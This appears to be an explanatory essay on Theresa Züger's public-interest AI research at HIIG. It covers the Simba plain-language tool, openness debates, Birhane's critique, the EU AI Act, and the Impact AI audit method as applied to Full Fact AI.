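In 2022 Züger and Asghari treated open code as the default and expected makers to justify any exception. The Simba team followed this rule as far as it could, publishing its code, its models and part of its training data. But Meta released little information about how it had trained Llama-3, so outsiders can inspect what HIIG added but not how the underlying model was trained. Hewett would have preferred a fully open model, but the team chose Llama-3 because it was efficient and gave better results than the others they tested.

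By 2025 Züger was also worried about who benefits from open source. Jungblut reports that large companies currently gain the most, because they build it into commercial products that often do little for the public. Züger still wanted code to be open, or at least accessible to auditors, and she wanted people to be able to keep using public-interest technology for public purposes. She said her field would spend years on the question of how to design licences for the common good.

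A licence that forbade commercial use would not count as open source under the usual definition, and it would shut out small firms along with large ones. Züger does not seem to want that, since her final report recommends that small and medium-sized European companies build the group's language models into their products.

In September 2025 she co-wrote *Yes, we are open?!* (Mayer, Knaus et al., 2025), a discussion paper on open science and AI that presents the results of a conference. Other contributors came from Wikimedia Deutschland and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same group wrote a policy paper, *Offenheit neu verhandeln* ("Renegotiating openness", 2025). Both titles fit a shift from treating openness as a fairly simple default to asking who benefits from it.

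### One model for everything

In the article, Jungblut describes AI enthusiasts as selling a "one-solution-fits-all technology". Züger similarly said that AI is not always the best or most robust solution, especially for core social problems. Jungblut adds that it is not always the most ecologically sustainable one either. A team that starts with a specific problem can ask whether it needs AI at all, while a company with a general-purpose model has to find uses for it. Jungblut also writes that small projects often adapt existing models, which takes less energy than training new ones.

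Simba fits this description, but general-purpose models have made it harder to justify. In 2026 anybody can ask a commercial assistant to rewrite a German letter in plain language, and the result is very probably better than what a fine-tuned model from 2024 produces. Simba's makers therefore need a new explanation of why their system is better than the alternatives.

Part of the old answer still holds. People who read with difficulty may prefer a browser button to writing instructions for a chatbot. An authority may also want a model that it can run itself and that the supplier can't alter or withdraw. But browser makers can add a button, and other open models are available. The group's collections of simplified German texts will probably outlast the tool, since anyone can use them to test whichever model is best at the time. Knowledge of what struggling readers need would last even longer,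 but the group ran out of time to gather much of it.

### Birhane's objection

Abeba Birhane, who heads the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, thinks much of this work starts in the wrong place. She spoke about public-interest AI at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, for which Züger had served on a working group. In *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, Birhane describes three common versions of the idea. In the first, public institutions get resources to build their own models, usually in imitation of industry. In the second, "AI for good" projects apply AI to social problems, such as those covered by the Sustainable Development Goals. In the third, developers make existing systems less biased.

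Birhane argues that all three give the public more AI, when the cause of the problem is often a lack of political will or an imbalance of power. For example, an app that helps patients find a doctor does not increase the number of doctors. On this view, "AI for social good" is a false promise because it offers a technical remedy for problems that are mostly not technical.

*Funding AI for Good* (2025) supports part of her case. It examined 35 calls and grant announcements from 23 funders, worth about 410 million dollars. Most of them directed AI at large social problems that no single measure could fully solve. The funders were based in English-speaking countries, so the pattern may differ in Germany.

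Züger concedes much of this. She told RESET that AI can only be a small part of a solution, alongside social and political measures. Her datasets sort projects by the same goals Birhane mentions, but contain no evidence that any project has advanced any of them. Even Simba, which is free and non-commercial, depends on a model from one of the companies Birhane criticises.

But Birhane also writes that AI is inherently conservative and exploitative, whether a corporation or a charity runs it. That is too sweeping and fits badly with her own recommendations, which include Māori language technology as an example of local work. She accepts that it might be a mistake to dismiss every such project. She and Züger still disagree, largely about what to fund first. Birhane would support audits, investigative journalism, unions and lawsuits. Züger wants governments to restrict harmful AI and study its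 side effects, but also to help useful systems grow.

Simba is a difficult case for both of them. It could help a reader today with a page that an office may never rewrite. Hewett agrees that some bureaucratic processes should become simpler, but an office has one less reason to simplify them if it knows its readers have Simba.

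## The EU AI Act and her method for auditing AI projects

The EU AI Act, a 2024 law that sets duties according to a system's risk, is Europe's main tool for restricting harmful AI. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and then treats them worse in unrelated matters. It permits high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit, but their makers and users must follow rules on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Makers of chatbots must let people know they are talking to a machine. Most other software faces few new duties, though separate rules apply to the general-purpose models behind chatbots.

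As of December 2026, the Act is only partly in effect. Its bans have applied since February 2025. The original text scheduled most of the high-risk rules for August 2026, but *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the checks users of high-risk systems must carry out now begin on 2 December 2027. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* describes slow progress on the technical standards and delays in setting up enforcement authorities in many member states.

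### A legal minimum

Züger welcomes binding rules. In *The image of AI as a tool is far too simple*, an April 2026 interview for the magazine D+C (E+Z in German), she told Döbereiner that the EU AI Act is one of the most comprehensive AI laws in the world and one of the standards her team works from. But she treats the law as a minimum that every project must meet. In their introduction to the 2024 special issue, she and Asghari concluded that AI regulation reflects the public interest poorly.

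Simba, the tool that simplifies German, poses little risk, so the Act requires little of its makers and does not require them to show that it helps readers. A fraud detector like SyRI would probably count as high-risk. Its operator would have to guard against discrimination, but would not have to explain why the ministry chose software over a simpler form.

This is partly a sensible limit on the law, since few people would want a regulator to decide whether a chess program serves the public. The complaint is stronger when the user is a public authority, which owes citizens reasons for what it does to them.

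Züger has also interviewed and published people with their own views on regulation. Ulrike Klinger and Philipp Hacker think the Act is a step in the right direction, which is compatible with calling it a minimum. Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses want to go further and regulate how software is produced. Such rules would presumably cover the companies that supply the tools and infrastructure, as well as whoever deploys the finished system.

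The part of the Act closest to Züger's work is the fundamental rights impact assessment, which public bodies and some companies must carry out before they start using certain high-risk systems. Mantelero (2026) advises EU-funded researchers on these assessments in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, which is not official EU guidance. Under the method Rijo describes, an assessor rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right and does not average across rights, so good privacy protection can't cancel out discrimination. Organisations use these assessments to look for harm in their own plans, whereas Züger's team examines running systems from outside and also asks what good they do.

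### Why sustainability belongs with the public interest

The team calls its approach the Impact AI Method. In *Impact Matters!* (2026), Züger, State and Winter explain that they judge projects by the public interest and sustainability together. They take the pairing from Helmut Weidner, who argued in 2002 that under current global trends neither is possible without the other.

The public interest usually concerns a particular community at a particular time. Even Bozeman's long-run definition refers to one community. A town might hold an exemplary debate in which everyone has a say, and decide to run its services on AI. If the data centre takes its water from a dry region 500 kilometres away, people there will have had no say in the decision. Including sustainability in the assessment means considering the effects on that region and on people who aren't born yet.

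Sustainability has a different weakness in that its goals conflict. A data centre may create jobs but drain the groundwater, and the concept offers no procedure for choosing between them. Public interest theory provides one by requiring the people concerned to negotiate. Züger and colleagues add their own ranking to sustainability, putting the natural environment first, then society, then the economy, because society and the economy depend on the environment.

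### How an audit works

The team spent about eight months developing the method with Greenpeace Germany and Economy for the Common Good, an organisation with its own procedure for auditing companies. A council of eleven people from research, civil society and industry advised them. The researchers first tried the method on a project at HIIG.

An audit begins once a project has agreed to take part. The auditors read whatever they can find about it, from research papers to social media posts, and ask its staff for funding details, earlier audits and technical documentation. They also interview independent experts in the project's field. For a fact-checking tool, for example, an expert might explain which errors do the most damage in a newsroom. The auditors then adapt their questions to the project.

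At least four interviews follow. In two of them, an organisational lead answers questions about how the project makes decisions and about its social, environmental and economic effects. In the other two, a technical lead explains the model and data, then their energy use, safety and possible reuse. The January 2026 version has 218 questions on 68 topics. Some are factual, such as how many parameters the model has, and others are about reasons, such as why the team chose AI over non-AI options.

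The auditors also ask for the project's theory of change, an account of how its activities are supposed to lead to the intended effect. A team that says its app strengthens democracy would have to explain the steps that lead from downloading the app to, say, a better-informed vote.

Friederike Rohde and colleagues had earlier proposed 19 sustainability criteria for AI, with indicators that often need only a yes or no answer. Züger and colleagues built on that work but chose mostly open questions. The difference matters most for participation. Züger and Asghari set no minimum for it in 2022, and the auditors don't either, but they ask for an example of how the views of affected people influenced the work, so a list of workshops isn't enough.

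Afterwards the researchers code the transcripts. They label each passage with the criterion it bears on, so that a remark about complaints ends up beside everything else about participation, and they add new labels for subjects they had not expected. They then answer a question for each criterion and give the answer one of five colours, from green to red. The January version has 32 criteria in six groups:

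| Group | Criteria | Example of what the auditors judge |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 7 | Does convincing evidence show that the project achieved its intended outcomes? |
| Transparency and participation | 4 | Does the project let third parties check the system? |
| Model and data | 4 | Do the data suit the task? |
| Social sustainability | 10 | Do people choose for themselves whether to use the system? |
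| Environmental sustainability | 4 | Did the team sufficiently consider energy use and emissions? |
| Economic sustainability | 3 | Is the team working to keep the project going? |

Züger and colleagues don't issue labels or claim that an audit can verify that a system is in the public interest. This fits the theory that a community has to negotiate what is in the public interest, which an auditor can't settle by assigning a colour.

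### Impact or good intentions?

Few of the method's 32 criteria measure impact, even though the word is in its name. Only one deals directly with whether the project achieved its goals. Many of the others concern how carefully the team has thought about a subject, including almost all of the environmental ones.

Suppose one team measures its project's emissions every month, finds that they are high and explains frankly why it accepts them. Another team runs a tiny model on an old laptop and has never thought about emissions. A literal reading of the criteria would favour the first team's project. A sensible auditor would probably correct for this, but the criteria give no guidance on how to do so.

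Most of the assessment questions also depend on words such as "convincing" or "sufficient", so two auditors could reasonably give the same answer different colours. The team plans to describe the best and worst case for each criterion, which should help auditors agree.

The number of criteria has already fallen. HIIG's *Impact AI*, the project's page as of December 2026, lists seven steps and 25 criteria. The team refines the method with each case. The sources have changed too. The January paper's list of core literature doesn't include the UN's principles for its own use of AI, but in April Züger said that they had inspired the criteria, and HIIG's *Call for Projects* of October 2026 says the assessment builds on them. Fitting the criteria to those principles probably explains part of the reduction.

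### Full Fact AI

The first case the project presents is Full Fact AI, software from the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact. It does much the same job as Claimspotting, the group's own tool, but on a larger scale. According to Full Fact's *How we use AI in our editorial work*, more than 45 organisations in 30 countries have used it.

Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* describes how the software scores each claim for "checkworthiness", the likelihood that it deserves a fact checker's time, and lists the top claims by topic each morning. One morning the software picked out a misreported study on prostate cancer screening. A fact checker contacted the study's author, who corrected the report and alerted a newspaper, which also published a correction.

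Züger, State and Winter published their assessment report on the tool in 2026. HIIG says it covers strengths, possible improvements and recommendations. Such an audit has to deal with a theory of change like the one in the prostate cancer story, in which software finds a claim, a person checks it and a newspaper corrects it. Auditors can ask how often each step happens. But Full Fact presumably wants the public to end up believing fewer false things, and interviews with its staff can't establish whether that happens.

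The tool does well on human oversight. People write all of Full Fact's own fact checks, and at least two senior colleagues review each one. This protects readers against wrong verdicts but, as with Claimspotting, not against claims that the filter misses. Language models often work better in some languages than in others, so politicians in one country could escape scrutiny that those in a neighbouring country get. The auditors cover this in their standard questions by asking a technical lead which factors affect the model's performance and how the team evaluated them.

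### Evidence from people who agreed to give it

The four core interviews are all with people who work for the project under audit. The auditors interview users and affected people only where they consider it necessary and relevant, which is an odd choice given the weight Züger's theory puts on participation. Interviews with affected people ought to be compulsory, because they may know about problems that the project's staff don't. For example, the organisational lead may believe that the complaints address works well, while someone who wrote to it three times and got no reply knows that it doesn't.

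The team also hopes to run experiments on models and data where a project allows it. Researchers could test a tool like Full Fact AI by feeding it claims in several languages that fact checkers had already judged important and counting how many it missed, which would be much better evidence than an interview.

Because participation is voluntary, teams with something to hide are unlikely to apply. HIIG also admits only projects that publicly claim to serve society or sustainability, already operate and will stay in use for at least another year, which excludes the prototypes that make up much of the field. HIIG plans 15 case studies over five years (*Impact AI*, 2025). Even if all of them were rated green, they would be weak evidence about "AI for good" as a whole.

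Auditors probably learn more about a project that volunteers than an opponent could, but they never see the worst projects. A project that wants advice may hand over its documentation in the first week, whereas the groups that sued over SyRI never saw its risk model, even though they won.

Comparing the results is difficult too. By April the team had audited two projects, one on disinformation and one on democratic opinion formation, both run by established NGOs. Züger and colleagues found that even projects with similar aims needed some questions of their own. They consider the audits comparable because most questions and all the criteria stay the same. That is plausible for documentation, which is much the same everywhere, but less so for results. The owners of a robot that collects rubbish from the seabed can weigh the rubbish, but there is no similarly direct way to measure whether people's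 opinions have improved.

A project is also free to ignore the advice it receives. Birhane and colleagues complained in 2024 that people often see AI audits as an academic exercise with no real-world consequences. Züger's team hopes to avoid this by publishing its results in a form non-specialists can read and by training others to carry out audits. Its 2027 fellowship will teach the method to journalists and company staff, among others. HIIG now says that outsiders conduct each assessment "or are at least involved in it", which is weaker than the external audit described in the January paper. If an organisation mostly assesses itself, the outsider may be useful mainly as a witness to the process.

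### Companies may now apply

In 2022 Züger and Asghari excluded projects whose main aim was profit. The 2026 call invites companies, and the project page welcomes for-profit organisations. Züger has not necessarily changed her mind, because she can audit a company without accepting that it serves the public interest. But none of the 32 criteria covers whether profit is the main aim. The auditors instead ask where the money comes from and how the project would keep its social goals if its owner changed.

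The new questions are an improvement because they deal directly with the risk that owners drop the public purpose when money is short. They also apply to a charity whose grant is about to end.

Züger doesn't expect the largest companies to apply for such an audit. When Döbereiner asked whether leading AI firms would want one, she replied that the trend was in the opposite direction, and that Big Tech companies had revised their existing goals in their sustainability reports.

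### Can any AI be sustainable?

Rainer Rehak's objection is more fundamental than any of these problems. If sustainable AI cannot exist under present conditions, no method can identify it.

Züger describes many of those conditions herself. In the D+C interview, she said generative AI uses a lot of energy, water and minerals, and that many of the data workers who train it earn little, have precarious jobs and suffer severe psychological stress. Poorer countries bear much of the burden while Western countries, above all the United States, profit. Her auditors raise a version of Rehak's objection with the projects, asking whether AI systems built on extraction and exploitative working conditions could ever be in the public interest or sustainable. They also ask how the team reflects on its own use of language models built that way.

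The team responds to Rehak that nobody can add up the benefits and burdens of AI for the whole world, so people have to judge it case by case. But individual cases are also hard to judge because, according to a 2025 HIIG blog post, robust data is lacking for comparing a system's environmental gains with the resources it consumes over its life cycle. The team has since published the AIMS-Templates (2026) for documenting the sustainability of AI systems, which could help supply this data if enough projects fill them in.

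Some effects also lie outside the system that the auditors examine. Suppose AI controls save a company 100 megawatt-hours of heating a year and use 5 to run. The auditors would find a net saving of 95. If the company spends the money it saved on a new building that uses 120 a year, its total consumption rises by 25. Züger calls this the rebound effect and says that researchers can determine it only in retrospect, as part of a wider evaluation.

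She also told Döbereiner that many of Big Tech's claims about AI and sustainability lack sufficient evidence. A February 2026 report by the analyst Ketan Joshi, which Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026) published with other campaign groups, supports this claim. Joshi found no case in which consumer generative AI systems such as ChatGPT had led to a substantial and verifiable cut in emissions. The publishers are campaigners, but a company with a good counterexample would have good reason to publish it.

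That finding concerns consumer chatbots, while most of Züger's positive examples are pattern-recognition systems that observe animals, analyse satellite images for reforestation or regulate the heating of buildings. These usually need less data than generative AI, and a small one may not need a large data centre. Rehak's claim is therefore much more convincing for a project built on a commercial language model than for a camera that counts birds. The camera still contains mined metals, but if that disqualified it, hardly any electronic device would be sustainable, and the term would not help in choosing between projects.

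Judging AI projects case by case helps in choosing between them, but it does not answer Rehak well, because his argument is about the conditions they share. A thousand projects could each pass an audit and together support an industry that uses too much water. Züger accepts that people may have to change those conditions politically. Her auditors can advise a charity to use a smaller model, but only a government can limit how much groundwater a data centre pumps or set minimum conditions for data workers.
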